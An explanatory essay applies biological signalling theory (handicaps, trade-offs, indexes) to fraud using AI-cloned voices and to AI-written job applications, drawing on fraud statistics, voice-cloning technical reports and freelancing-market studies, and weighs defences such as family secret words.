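# Whether honest signals of identity survive cheap AI voice cloning

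## Signals, mimics and cloned voices

Voice cloning software uses a recording of a person to generate new speech in that person's voice. Fraudsters use it in phone calls, where the listener often has only the voice to identify the caller. TechRadar's *‘It 100% sounded just like her’*, published in September 2026, retells one suspected case. A user of the social network X took a call from someone who sounded like the user's wife and said she had forgotten her wallet and needed the credit card to pay for petrol. The real wife was at home with the user, and she drives an electric car. The user noticed an odd cadence but thought the voice was exactly hers, and admitted that the trick would have worked if she had been out and the story had not involved petrol. The user did not record the call, so nobody can confirm that the voice was cloned.

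This kind of deception is common among animals, and biologists describe it with three roles. The wife is the model, whose voice somebody copied. The caller is the mimic. The X user is the receiver, who has to tell the two apart. When a cuckoo lays an egg that looks like its host's eggs, the host's egg is the model, the cuckoo's egg is the mimic and the host is the receiver.

A signal is a feature or act that evolved, or that somebody designed, to change a receiver's behaviour by conveying something. A cue also informs others, but it did not evolve for that purpose and nobody designed it to. The carbon dioxide in a sleeper's breath is a cue that mosquitoes use to find the sleeper. In a phone call, the words "it's me" are a signal, while traffic noise in the background is a cue to where the caller is. If a fraudster plays traffic noise to mislead the listener, the noise becomes a signal.

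An honest signal, in the technical sense used here, is one that is true often enough for receivers to gain, on average, by responding to it. Suppose that helping a spouse who really is stranded is worth $20 and that paying a mimic costs $2,000. Responding is then worthwhile on average as long as fewer than about one such call in a hundred is fake. One fake does not make the signal dishonest, but many cheap fakes can, even if genuine callers behave just as before. Biologists disagree about what keeps fakes rare. The handicap principle of the Israeli biologist Amotz Zahavi attributes this to the burden that signalling places on honest senders, while a rival account holds that it depends only on whether a cheat would gain by faking.

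An identity signature is a trait that differs between individuals but stays constant within each one, so it can identify its bearer. A voice qualifies, though imperfectly, since colds, moods and age all alter it. Because it stays fairly constant, a mother can recognise her son's voice after a year abroad, and somebody who wants to copy it can use a recording from last year.

### Four separate questions

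A voice raises several separate questions: who is speaking, whether the speaker is human, where the sound came from and whether the words are true. When a voice sounds right, the receiver is tempted to answer them all at once, but the answer to one can easily be yes when the answer to another is no. People who have lost their speech to motor neurone disease can talk through a synthetic copy of their own voice, so the speaker is who he or she seems to be even though a machine makes the sound. A fraudster who alters his voice with a program is human, but he isn't the person he seems to be. Somebody could take a real recording of a daughter crying from an old video and play it down the line; the voice would be hers, but her parents would learn nothing from it about where she is now. The real wife in the petrol story could also have made the call and lied about the wallet.

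The distinction matters because each remedy addresses only part of the problem. A provenance mark (a signature, label or watermark giving the source of a recording or call) helps establish where the audio came from. A personhood credential, a digital proof that its holder is one real person, may not show which person. A family password helps establish who is speaking. None of them shows whether what the speaker says is true. Software that detects synthetic speech cannot replace the password, because it would flag the patient with motor neurone disease and let through the old recording of the daughter.

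### How much a familiar voice proves

The strength of a piece of evidence depends on a comparison. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the sender is genuine than if the sender is a mimic:

likelihood ratio = P(evidence, if genuine) ÷ P(evidence, if mimic)

Before hearing the voice, the receiver estimates the odds that the caller is genuine, and afterwards multiplies them by the ratio. In the petrol call, suppose the wife sounds like herself in 98 of every 100 calls she makes, and a stranger imitating her without software succeeds once in 100 attempts (both numbers are invented). The ratio is 98, so a receiver who began with even odds would now be about 99 percent sure that it is her.

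If the stranger has a clone that passes 80 times in 100, the ratio drops to 98 ÷ 80, or about 1.2, and the same receiver ends up only 55 percent sure. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (Xavier, 2025) reports that listeners in a 2024 experiment by Barrington and colleagues mistook a clone for the person it copied at roughly that rate. Only the mimic's chance of sounding like the wife has changed, but a receiver who still trusts voices according to the old ratio will give them far too much weight.

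Other evidence may still be worth a great deal. Say that a wife with an electric car would ask for petrol money in one genuine call out of 1,000, while three mimics in ten, not knowing what she drives, would try that story. The ratio is 1 to 300 against. Multiplied by the 1.2 from the voice, it takes even odds to about 245 to 1 that the call is fake. (Multiplying like this is only legitimate if the two pieces of evidence are independent once it is given who is calling, which seems fair here: how good the clone is has little to do with whether the fraudster knows about the car.)

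### How software copies a voice

Text-to-speech cloning commonly uses two networks. An encoder reduces a recording to a short list of numbers that summarises the speaker's characteristics. A second network uses those numbers to turn a text into speech in the speaker's voice.

ZONOS3-Mini, a small system from the San Francisco company Zyphra, is one example. Its encoder reduces a voice to 192 numbers, according to *ZONOS3-Mini Technical Report* (Clark, Mejjoute and colleagues, 2026). The encoder's design comes from speaker verification, the technology that checks whether a caller's voice matches one on file, so progress in recognising voices directly helps in forging them. The second network works in a compressed code, with 15 slices for each second of sound, and a decoder turns the slices back into audio. It trained on 6.1 million hours of speech and learned how people talk in general, so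 it needs only a short clip to indicate which person to sound like. Earlier systems had to learn each speaker separately and often needed hours of recordings.

In the last stage of training, the model produced eight versions of each sentence. A scoring program rewarded versions that speech-recognition software could transcribe correctly and, with much less weight, those that speaker-recognition software rated as close to the original voice. Host birds that throw out poorly matched eggs put somewhat similar pressure on cuckoo eggs, but over many generations.

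Averaged over 55 sets of recordings in dozens of languages, the clones scored 81.2 out of 100 for similarity to the speaker, while genuine recordings of the same speakers scored 73.8. A clone can score higher because it copies a single clip, whereas a person's voice varies from day to day. The clones' scores are somewhat inflated, because Clark and colleagues used the same recognition software for the training rewards and for the test. On recordings made outside controlled conditions, the real speakers scored slightly higher, 79.3 to 77.3. Still, on the clean recordings, a checker who responded to clones by demanding a closer match would start turning away real speakers before clones, an error known as false rejection.

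The 192 numbers describe how somebody sounds, but contain no information about what that person knows or would plausibly ask for. The petrol story failed on that point, even though the voice had already passed.

Voice conversion is a related technique that starts from speech instead of text. A person talks, and the program replaces the speaker's voice with another while keeping the words and much of the timing and emotion. *Zero-VC* (2026) describes a converter that processes one second of speech in 0.063 seconds on a server CPU, without waiting for the sounds that come next. The X user suspected a filter of this kind because the answers came too fast for a machine that had to compose them, which is a reasonable inference but still a guess.

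### What a copy costs

Developers advertise voice cloning from very short recordings. The Qwen Team (2026), in *Qwen3-TTS Technical Report*, credits its model with "state-of-the-art 3-second voice cloning". This is a developer's claim about its own product and does not establish that three seconds work as well as thirty. Xavier repeats a figure of an 85 percent match from three seconds of audio and attributes it to an experiment. However, Xavier cites the same source for a consumer survey by McAfee, which sells security software, so this figure is also best treated as a vendor's claim.

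Better evidence comes from *Alania-2*, in which Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues (2026) built a Turkish system for telephone assistants and looked at how much the length of the recording helps. They found that 20 to 30 seconds works best. About two minutes of extra training on a single speaker then raised the likeness well above that of an instant clone. INTERPOL's 2026 fraud assessment, as summarised in Help Net Security's *Global fraud losses climb to $442 billion*, mentions kits on dark-web markets that make voice and video clones from as little as 10 seconds of audio. So a few seconds of audio probably gives some likeness, and half a minute a good one. Many people have posted more than half a minute of their speech online.

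The software can be free. The Qwen Team released its models under a licence that lets anyone use them, and Zyphra published its model too. Clark and colleagues report that ZONOS3-Mini runs in real time on a Pixel 9 phone and on a MacBook Air laptop, inside a web browser. On one data-centre processor, it can produce up to 457 seconds of speech every second. If such a processor rents for $10 an hour, an hour of cloned speech costs about two cents at that speed.

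Speed is no longer much of an obstacle to live conversation. The smaller Qwen model produces its first sound 97 milliseconds after receiving text, by its developers' measurements, and ZONOS3-Mini takes under 0.8 seconds on the phone and under 0.45 on the laptop. These delays don't include the time a person or chatbot needs to work out what to say, which adds a pause that voice conversion avoids because a human is doing the talking.

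Imitating a voice is now almost free, but a fraudster still needs a number to ring, a story that fits the victim and a way of moving the money, and still runs some risk of arrest. Much of this takes labour. INTERPOL (2026) estimates that hundreds of thousands of people are in scam centres worldwide, many of them trafficking victims forced to work there. A fraudster weighs the cost of faking and the expected penalty against the expected gain. For anyone impersonating a relative, imitating the voice used to be a large cost, which has now nearly vanished.

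### What the loss figures cover

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), the newest official count for the United States, compiles public complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center. It records $20.9 billion in losses for 2025 and, for the first time, counts the complaints that mention artificial intelligence.

| Type of crime | Complaints | Losses | Complaints mentioning AI | Losses in those complaints |
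|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government impersonation | 32,424 | $798 million | 260 | $7 million |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3,047 million | 135 | $30 million |
| Confidence and romance fraud | 23,159 | $929 million | 626 | $19 million |
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8,649 million | 4,356 | $632 million |
| All types | 1,008,597 | $20,877 million | 22,364 | $893 million |

In business email compromise, fraudsters pose, sometimes by phone, as an executive or a supplier to get a payment. Confidence fraud includes the "distress" scam, in which a supposed relative begs for money. The FBI puts losses to distress scams at just over $5 million, well under one percent of the AI-related total. About 71 percent of that total comes from investment fraud, where AI often means chatbot scripts or fake celebrity endorsements. Government impersonation is a large crime, but less than one percent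 of complaints about it mention AI.

The right-hand columns cover every complaint that mentions artificial intelligence, whether it involved voices, text or images, so they are not a measure of voice cloning. The AI label also depends on what victims believed and chose to write down. The FBI argues that the gap between the $632 million labelled as AI-related and the $8.6 billion total for investment fraud shows that many victims do not realise how far AI was involved. The FBI may well be right, but the gap would look the same if most of those fraudsters had not used AI. The label did not exist before 2025, so there are no earlier figures for comparison.

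International figures are less certain. INTERPOL warned in March 2026 that fraud enhanced by AI is 4.5 times more profitable than traditional methods. Help Net Security reports this as something investigators believe. Even if the ratio is right, AI may not be the cause, because the best-organised gangs may have adopted it first. The same assessment cites worldwide losses of $442 billion in 2025 from financial fraud of every kind, with or without AI. INTERPOL called that figure "one estimate" and warned of heavy under-reporting, but the opening of Rediff's *Interpol Warns of Soaring Financial Fraud Fueled by AI* (2026) states it as fact, without that caution.

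The $5 million figure for distress scams is the closest thing to an official number for cloned voices of relatives, but the true figure could be higher or lower. Some victims never report. Others learn that the caller was an impostor but never find out what produced the voice. That could easily happen in a case like the fake kidnapping in Nautilus' *The Dangers of AI Voice Clones* (2026), where a mother wired $5,400 before reaching her daughter at work. A frightened parent might also mistake a sobbing stranger's unaltered voice for their daughter's and report a clone in good faith.

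## What keeps a signal honest

The mother in the fake kidnapping wired money because she believed a voice on the phone. If believing voices usually cost people money, they would stop, and fraudsters would gain nothing by imitating them. Animals face the same problem. A male bird gains if females think he is healthier than he is, so every male has a reason to exaggerate his display. If the display always misled females, they would do better to ignore it. Yet in many species females choose mates by their displays and often learn something true about them. Biologists have argued for fifty years about why.

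### Peacocks and diplomas

In 1975, Zahavi proposed that a peacock's train is a reliable sign of strength because it makes it harder for the bird to survive. Only a strong male can carry a large train and live, he argued, so a female who sees one knows that its owner is strong. Zahavi thought that ornaments spread because of the harm they do, whereas Darwin had thought that they spread in spite of it, by winning enough matings to make up for it. Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, trace how Zahavi came to argue that every signal in nature has to be wasteful, since only an animal with plenty has resources to waste. "In order to be reliable, signals have to be costly", he wrote with Avishag Zahavi in 1997.

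The economist Michael Spence had described a similar mechanism among job applicants in 1973. Suppose that employers cannot see ability and pay graduates $40,000 more than other workers (the numbers are invented). A degree costs an able student $25,000 in fees and effort, but would cost a less able student $60,000 because of the extra years and tutoring needed. Only able students enrol, so employers can identify them by the degree even if the course teaches nothing useful. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) explain that every worker could improve the chance of being hired by making more effort, but only the abler ones find it worthwhile.

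If the able student had a scholarship and loved studying, she would give up nothing to earn the degree. It would still work as a signal, because a less able student would have to spend $60,000 to gain $40,000. But if a printer starts selling convincing diplomas for $500, the degree stops working as a signal, however much the able students paid for theirs.

Many biologists doubted Zahavi's idea until Alan Grafen modeled it mathematically. In *Biological Signals as Handicaps*, Grafen (1990) imagined males who differ in a quality that females cannot see. Each male chooses how much to advertise, and females guess his quality from the advertising. Grafen looked for a stable pair of rules, one for each sex, such that no individual could do better by following a different rule. He assumed that advertising lowers a male's fitness and that a better reputation with females raises it. He also assumed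 that the fitness lost to extra advertising, relative to the fitness gained from a better reputation, is smaller for a high-quality male than for a low-quality one. Under these assumptions, a stable pair of rules exists in which each male's advertising reveals his true quality.

Grafen then proved a result in the other direction. If a signalling system is stable, and if better males advertise more and males gain from being thought better, then the signal must be honest and advertising must in itself reduce a male's fitness, more so for worse males. He concluded that a trait that really does signal quality "must be a handicap".

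One of Grafen's examples shows the sizes involved. A male's quality is his chance of surviving if he advertises at the minimum level of 1. His chance at any higher level is his quality raised to the power of that level, so a male of quality 0.8 who advertises at level 2 survives with probability 0.8², or 0.64. If he survives, his number of mates is proportional to the cube of the quality that females credit him with. Suppose the worst male has quality 0.2 and advertises at level 1. By Grafen's formula, a male of quality 0.8 then advertises at about 6.9, which lowers his chance of survival to 21 percent. This is barely higher than the worst male's 20 percent, but if he survives he gets 64 times as many mates. The worst male could attract as many by advertising at 6.9, but his chance of surviving to mate would fall to about one in 70,000.

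### Whose cost matters

In that example, the worst male is stopped from copying the best male by the cost he would bear himself, not by the high cost the best male bears. Grafen knew that cost alone was not enough, and wrote that the signal could not work if it were equally costly to good and bad males. But he also concluded that males signal in this way because it is costly, and his critics think that this explanation relies on the wrong cost.

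Peter Hurd in 1995 and Michael Lachmann and colleagues in 2001 published models in which signals stay honest even though honest senders lose nothing by sending them. Thomas Getty argued that better males gain more for what they put into a display, which makes the display efficient rather than wasteful. Penn and Számadó denied that Grafen had modelled a handicap at all. They read his mathematics as supporting a different idea from Zahavi's 1977 work, that males adjust their displays to their condition and to what they can bear.

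Grafen proved that a signal must be costly, but his critics can explain how it could be free by separating the cost of a little more signalling from the cost of the whole signal. In every one of these models, a little more advertising at a stable point must lower a male's fitness at least as much as it raises it, or he would advertise more. The large total cost to honest males comes from Grafen's assumption that any advertising at all lowers fitness.

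Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, dropped that assumption and worked out the general case. Think of a chick begging its parent for food. Let z be the amount it asks for, ẑ the amount the parent would want to give if it knew how hungry the chick was, and B the benefit of the food to the chick. For begging to be honest, the act of begging must change the chick's fitness by an amount T of this form (further terms can follow, without affecting the result):

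T = D − B′ · (z − ẑ) − (½B″ + ε) · (z − ẑ)²

Here B′ and B″ are the slope and curvature of the benefit at ẑ, and ε is any positive number. The middle term cancels the incentive to ask for slightly more than ẑ. The last term ensures that the chick is worse off if it asks for more or less than ẑ. An honest chick asks for exactly ẑ, so both terms are zero and only D remains. The conditions for honesty don't restrict D, which can be negative, zero or positive, so honest begging may harm the chick, do it no harm or even do it good.

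Laboratory evidence also supports this. In *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (2022), an experiment with human players, Számadó's group varied the cost of honest signals and, separately, whether different kinds of player faced different trade-offs. The group reports that players were honest whenever the trade-offs differed in the right way, whether honest signals had a cost, were free or earned a bonus. This is good evidence that the payoff for cheating is enough to determine whether players signal honestly in a game with known payoffs, but it cannot show what deters cheats outside the laboratory.

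The field evidence is harder to interpret. Penn and Számadó cite studies of peacock trains, deer antlers and bowerbird bowers that failed to find the expected costs, which counts against Zahavi. They and their co-authors also cite Malte Andersson's 1982 experiment on male widowbirds' tails as showing that a conspicuous tail is a good investment, not a wasteful one. This evidence seems weaker, because Grafen would also expect a conspicuous tail to bring enough matings to outweigh its costs.

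### Trade-offs, and the defenders' reply

Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2025), in *A general signalling theory*, propose to replace the handicap principle altogether. Their central concept is the trade-off, where an animal can have more of one thing only by having less of another, as when a male who puts more into courtship has less left for survival. They compare the trade-off to an exchange rate. A male in good condition gets more matings for each bit of survival he gives up. Receivers can infer quality from a signal when individuals of different quality face different exchange rates, because each then does best with a different signal. If everyone faces the same rate, the same signal is best for all of them, and receivers can't infer quality from it.

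Számadó and colleagues use the same idea to explain deception, which Zahavi largely left out. If an edible butterfly can grow a warning pattern on the same terms as a poisonous one, both will grow it, and the edible one's pattern will be deceptive. How much a signal endangers its sender has little to do with whether it is honest. A bird that feigns a broken wing deceives the predator, even though it puts itself in danger by drawing the predator towards it. Fromhage and Henshaw (2022), in *The balance model of honest sexual signaling*, reach a compatible view of displays that reduce survival. An animal's fitness is its mating success multiplied by its survival, so putting nearly all its resources into one of them results in low fitness. Males with more resources therefore put more into both, and larger displays go with higher quality without any need for waste.

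The trade-off theory's weakness is that it fits almost anything. Infinitely many trade-offs would make a given signal honest, so a biologist who finds an honest signal can always suppose that one of them explains it. Researchers can test the theory only by specifying a trade-off beforehand and changing it, as in the 2022 experiment.

The best reply for the costly-signalling side is *A general model of biological signals, from cues to handicaps* (Biernaskie, Perry and Grafen, 2018). It accepts that honest signals can do the signaller almost no harm and that honesty depends on how much a faker would lose, but it also offers an explanation of why some signals are extravagant. In the model, a trait such as tail length starts out as a cue. Each male has a best tail length for flying, which is greater for better males, and females begin to choose mates by tail length. If the best length rises steeply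 with quality, a poor male could pass as a good one only by growing a tail far too long for him, so good males can keep their tails close to the best length for flying. If the best length rises only slightly with quality, a poor male loses little by faking, and good males have to grow longer and longer tails to stand apart. Halving the rate at which the best length rises with quality doubles the exaggeration that the model predicts for males of very high quality.

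So handicaps may well exist where easy faking forces honest senders to bear them. Számadó and colleagues object that calling all this "costly signalling" perpetuates a bad name. They may be right, but the disagreement is now mostly about names and how much waste there is in nature. Both sides now accept that a signal can be honest without burdening honest senders, provided that faking it brings no net gain.

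### When faking pays

Whether faking pays depends on five quantities. Let c be what one attempt costs the cheat, p the chance that the receiver believes it and G the gain if so. Let q be the chance that somebody catches the cheat and F the penalty. An average attempt brings in pG and costs c + qF. Cheating therefore fails to pay when

c + qF ≥ pG

This is the cheating condition. What the honest sender pays does not appear in it.

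In an example with invented figures, a fraudster pretends to be a relative in trouble and hopes to get $5,000. The expected penalty, qF, is $100, which could be a 1 percent chance of losing $10,000. "Belief" here means that the victim pays, not merely that they think the voice sounds right.

| Method | Cost of faking (c) | Chance of belief (p) | Expected gain (pG) | Cost plus expected penalty (c + qF) | Average result |
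|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hired impressionist | $2,000 | 10% | $500 | $2,100 | loses $1,600 |
| Voice clone | $5 | 30% | $1,500 | $105 | makes $1,395 |
| Voice clone, family uses a secret word | $5 | 0.1% | $5 | $105 | loses $100 |

If a fraudster needs an impressionist to imitate a relative's voice, the fraud is unprofitable, and the family can trust voices without thinking about it. Voice cloning makes the fraud profitable. A secret word makes it unprofitable again, and the real relative only has to remember the word and say it.

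The secret doesn't have to be perfect. With a clone at $5, the fraudster breaks even when 2.1 percent of calls succeed, so any check that keeps the success rate below that level is enough. But the break-even point depends on the fraudster's gain and costs, so a precaution that protects a household today may fail for a bank, or for the same household once calls become cheaper. If the target is a company's finance department and the gain is $500,000, the same secret leaves an expected gain of $500 against costs of $105, and the fraud is profitable again. If the fraudster works from a country where nobody will prosecute, the $100 expected cost of prosecution disappears, and the attack on the family exactly breaks even. Automated dialling that cut the cost of a call from $5 to $1 would then make it profitable.

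The condition assumes a fraudster who knows these numbers and works with averages, but a beginner may lose money for some time before giving up. It also assumes a fixed chance of belief, although people who hear about many fakes become harder to convince, whether the caller is a real relative or a fraudster. And it is stricter than honesty requires, because receivers may still gain on average if cheating pays but few people can try it.

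### A voice costs its owner nothing

A signal can be honest without burdening honest senders. A daughter who phones her parents sounds like herself without effort, and would even if she tried not to. Before AI voice cloning, people could trust a voice on the telephone because a stranger would have had to find, hire and coach an impressionist, who would probably have failed.

So making honest callers pay would not repair the damage. If phone companies charged $20 for every call, a voice would be a costly signal, but the fraudster with the clone would still make $1,375 per attempt. A burden on callers only helps if it falls much more heavily on the mimic. In Számadó and colleagues' terms, the problem is that a stranger can now produce the daughter's voice almost as easily as she can, much like the edible butterfly and the poisonous one.

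The cheat's side of the condition can still be changed. The person receiving the call can raise c by asking for something the software does not supply, such as a visit in person or an index, a signal physically tied to what it indicates. They can also lower p by using a shared secret or calling back on a known number. Police and phone companies can raise qF by tracing calls and prosecuting, much as some animals attack a weak rival that displays as a strong one. Banks can reduce G by holding large transfers for a day. In the example, with belief at 30 percent, deterring the fraudster would require raising the cost of a call from $5 to $1,400 or the expected penalty from $100 to $1,495. Agreeing on a secret word over dinner cuts belief by a factor of 300. Lowering p is by far the easiest of these changes, at least for people who know each other.

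Families are also protected because their members mostly want the same things. A wife who asks her husband to collect her from the station has nothing to gain by naming the wrong one, so he can believe her even though lying would take no more effort. Language itself may depend on such common interests. Wacewicz (2021), in *Why Are no Animal Communication Systems Simple Languages?*, agrees with the biologist Michael Beecher that many animals seem clever enough for a rudimentary language, but that their interests conflict too much for one to develop.

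Common interest does not protect against a mimic, though, because the mimic is a third party who doesn't share it. It can even increase the gain from imitating a relative, because relatives have so little reason to doubt one another. The husband acts at once on what his wife tells him, without asking for evidence, and he would do the same for a fraudster who passes for her.

### What happened to job applications

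Nobody has measured how much less people trust voices on the phone since cloning became cheap. Economists have measured something close to this for written job applications, using internal records from Freelancer.com, a website where employers post short digital tasks and workers apply with a price and a brief written proposal.

Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications to about 61,000 coding jobs, which had budgets of $30 to $250 and were posted between January 2021 and July 2024. They had a language model score proposals from 0 to 18, mainly for how well each one fitted the job. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same worker got no points for fit. They measured effort by the time between a worker's first look at the job and the application.

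Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the proposals worked much as Spence would have expected. When the same worker spent longer on an application, its score went up. Workers who had spent longer were also more likely, once hired, to finish the job with a five-star rating. Employers favored better proposals, and an improvement of one standard deviation helped a worker's chances as much as a price cut of about $26. The average application took only a minute and a half, so very little effort was enough to keep the signal informative, as long as workers could not avoid it.

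In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes a proposal with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 for proposals from before ChatGPT, and those that took more time tended to score lower. By the spring and summer of 2024, employers valued a proposal one standard deviation better only as much as a $15 price cut. The time a worker spent on a proposal still predicted a five-star rating, but the proposal's score no longer did, so employers couldn't tell from the writing which workers were careful and likely to do better work.

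Some of this may have other causes, since the number of applications per job roughly doubled and more of them came from newcomers. But the scores jumped in the month the tool arrived, even when Galdin and Silbert compared each worker's applications only with that worker's earlier ones.

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2026) studied 5.8 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs, from three months before the tool's launch to five months after it. They measured how much the wording of each letter overlapped with that of the job post. Because only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, they could compare workers with and without access, before and after the launch. Employers could not see who had it. Access raised the average overlap by 0.16 standard deviations, and using the tool raised it by 1.31. Overlap rose most for workers who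 had written the most generic letters, so the letters of good and bad writers became more alike.

Employers reacted within a month. The link between a well-fitted letter and a callback (a private conversation with the employer) fell by 52 percent, and the link with job offers disappeared. The link with callbacks fell by 70 percent for letters written with the tool, and by 36 percent even for letters written without it. Some of the workers who didn't use the tool may have used ChatGPT instead. Others presumably wrote every word themselves, but their letters counted for less because employers could not tell them from the rest. Employers who had hired before discounted the letters by 51 percent, compared with 28 percent for newcomers.

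Employers turned to a signal that is harder to fake, the worker's reputation score, which sums up past jobs and reviews on the site. The link between this score and callbacks rose by 22 percent. To fake a work history, somebody has to complete many jobs and satisfy the people who paid for them, which takes months and is much the same as being a good worker. In the cheating condition, this means employers moved from a signal whose c had fallen sharply to one whose c was still high. The move favours established workers over beginners, who have no history to show. Reputation's influence on final offers, however, did not change significantly.

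The comparison between workers with and without access is good evidence that the tool changed the letters. The evidence on employers is weaker, since it mostly compares the whole market before and after the launch, and OpenAI had released GPT-4 only five weeks before the launch. Both studies use the same website, so their agreement is weak evidence about other labour markets.

The results so far are observations, but the most quoted figures from Galdin and Silbert come from a simulation. They estimated a model of the market from data before ChatGPT, then removed all written signals and left everything else unchanged. In the simulated market, employers hired workers from the top fifth in ability 19 percent less often and workers from the bottom fifth 14 percent more often. Average wages fell by 5 percent, and the combined benefit to workers and employers fell by 1 percent. Hiring shifted partly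 because abler workers on this site tend to ask for more money, so they lose out when employers can judge by little except price. The damage would be smaller in a market where the best workers also charged the least.

Cui and colleagues studied actual hiring over the first five months and found no change in the share of jobs filled or completed, in bids or in wages. These findings don't rule out the simulation's result, because the tool accounted for only about one letter in six, and the letters had lost only part of their value, whereas the simulation removes it all. Cui and colleagues also did not measure how able the hired workers were, which is where the simulation predicts the greatest change. They suggest that work histories made up for part of what the letters no longer showed. Galdin and Silbert's estimates give reason to doubt that this part was large, since reputation and the other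 visible facts about a worker explain only about 3 percent of the differences in ability.

### Ability and identity

The same mechanism applies to voices. In both cases, software made an informative signal easy to produce for people who previously could not or would not produce it, which gave receivers reason to trust it less. But the consequences differ, because a job application signals ability and a voice on the phone signals identity.

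Because ability comes in degrees, an employer who picks the second-best programmer loses only a little, which is partly why the total loss in the simulation is so small. With identity, the caller either is the daughter or is not, and a parent who gets it wrong may lose everything they send.

An able worker can also respond to easier imitation by trying harder, much as the male bird grows a longer tail when faking gets easier. Letters written with the site's tool were 0.29 percentage points more likely to lead to a job offer when workers spent about three minutes longer editing them. The average chance was only 0.44 percent. The editing may not be the cause, since workers may have spent more time on jobs that suited them anyway. The daughter can't respond by trying harder, because she can't sound more like herself than she already does.

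On the other hand, a shared password can distinguish the daughter from every stranger with almost no effort on her part, but no password can show that somebody programs well. The employers' remedy itself depends on identity, because a record of fifty satisfied clients is informative only if the applicant did the work. A fraudster who takes over a worker's account gets the whole record at once.

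## The voice as a mark of the body

A fraudster can take over a worker's record by stealing a password. A voice seems safer because it comes from the worker's body, which a fraudster can't steal. Biologists call this kind of signal an index, meaning that it is hard to fake because it is physically linked to what it indicates.

### Spiders and stags

The standard example is the funnel-web spider *Agelenopsis aperta*. *Deepfakes, Shallow Epistemic Graves* (2022), a philosophical paper on photographs and video, recounts the biologist Susan Riechert's findings from the 1970s. When two spiders compete for a web, each vibrates it, and the other can feel how heavy its rival is. If one outweighs the other by 10 percent or more, the lighter one retreats without a fight. A light spider can't shake the web like a heavy one because it lacks the weight. But when an experimenter put a weight on a lighter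 spider's back, the vibrations misled its opponent and the lighter spider won.

With a handicap, by contrast, a weak male could grow a long tail, but he would lose more by it than he gained. No amount of effort makes a light spider heavier. In terms of the cheating condition, faking is practically impossible for the spider until somebody attaches a weight to it. An index also differs from a cue. A spider that merely walks across the web shakes it too, and a rival could judge its weight from that, but walking didn't evolve to inform rivals.

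A red deer stag's roar is an index of his body size. The vocal tract, the passage from the larynx to the lips, strengthens some frequencies more than others, and these resonances are lower in a longer tract. The biologists David Reby and Karen McComb reported in 2003 that heavier stags had lower resonances. A roaring stag pulls his larynx down towards his breastbone, which makes him sound bigger. All stags do this, but a small stag's shorter neck limits how far his larynx can drop, so the roar still distinguishes large stags from small ones.

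The physical link between a human voice and the body can mislead listeners who infer too much from it. In *The Male Voice as a Dishonest Signal* (Rutter, 2025), listeners rated videos of men counting to five, after software had altered the men's pitch and resonances. The same man generally seemed stronger and better at fighting when his voice was deeper. Rutter also compared elite fighters with academics who had appeared on the same podcast, and found no objective difference in how masculine their voices were. A deep voice does come from the speaker's vocal folds and vocal tract, but it was a poor guide to who would win a fight.

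### What the body fixes and what the speaker changes

Identity is harder to indicate than size. Even if a voice accurately indicated the length of the speaker's throat, it might still not identify the speaker, because many people have throats of about that length.

A simple model shows what the body fixes. If the vocal tract were a plain tube of length L, closed at the larynx and open at the lips, its resonances would be

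Fₙ = (2n − 1) · v ÷ 4L

where v is the speed of sound, about 350 metres per second in warm breath, and n is 1 for the lowest resonance, 2 for the next and so on. A tube of 17.5 cm, roughly a man's tract, has its lowest resonance at 500 Hz. At 14 cm it is 625 Hz. No speaker can do much about this difference. But moving the tongue and jaw from "ee" to "ah" takes a man's lowest resonance from about 300 Hz to over 700, a bigger change than the one between the two tubes. Anyone comparing two recordings therefore has to allow for which words the speakers said.

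AIB's *What is Voice ID?*, the Irish bank's explanation for its customers, lists two physical features, the length of the vocal tract and the nasal passage, alongside cadence and accent, and concludes that a voice is as unique as a fingerprint. Cadence and accent are habits, which a speaker can change and an imitator can learn.

*The Voiceprint Fallacy* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews how much one person's voice varies. Pilots in a flight simulator spoke higher and louder under a heavier mental load. People raise their pitch for babies and alter their speech in noisy rooms. Over longer periods, ageing and hormones change the vocal folds, and a move to another region can change a person's vowels. Queen Elizabeth II's Christmas broadcasts show her vowels shifting towards more ordinary pronunciation between the 1950s and the early 1970s. Transgender women can train themselves to speak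 with a different pitch and different resonances.

Voices can still help to identify people. A feature is informative when it differs much more between speakers than within one speaker. But speakers overlap, so recordings of different people can be similar, and recordings of the same person can differ. Yang and colleagues conclude that a recording supports one explanation over another to some degree, and that nobody has shown each person to have a stable, unique "voiceprint".

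### The rise and fall of the voiceprint

During the Second World War, Bell Telephone Laboratories developed the sound spectrograph, which draws speech on paper as a pattern of energy across time and frequency. In a classified 1944 report, the early voiceprint researchers C.H.G. Gray and G.A. Kopp proposed using it to identify speakers on enemy radio. Analysts would compare each intercept with files on known speakers, then check the closest match by ear. Gray and Kopp knew that microphones, emotions and deliberate disguise could alter the pattern. They also wanted to record how common each vocal feature was, since sharing a rare feature is better evidence than sharing an ordinary one. The same reasoning underlies the likelihood ratio. There is no sign that anyone tested the method or used it in the war, and the report stayed secret until 1960.

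In 1962, Lawrence Kersta of Bell promoted a much simpler version. Examiners compared spectrograms of the same ten common words, mainly by eye. Kersta reported that they identified the speaker correctly 99.65 percent of the time. But these were closed-set tests, in which the right speaker is always among the candidates, so an examiner can succeed by choosing the nearest match, however poor the resemblance. Courts and banks have to allow for the possibility that the speaker is someone else.

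A larger study at Michigan State University, published in 1972, used 29 trained examiners and 34,996 comparisons. Under conditions closer to police work, examiners who had to reach a decision made about 6 percent false identifications and 13 percent false eliminations. If those are shares of the different-speaker and same-speaker pairs respectively, a declared match had a likelihood ratio of about 15 (87 ÷ 6). If 100 people were equally likely to have made a call and an examiner matched one of them to the recording, the probability that this person made it would be only about 13 percent. FBI examiners later reported error rates below 1 percent, but they reached a decision in only about a third of their comparisons.

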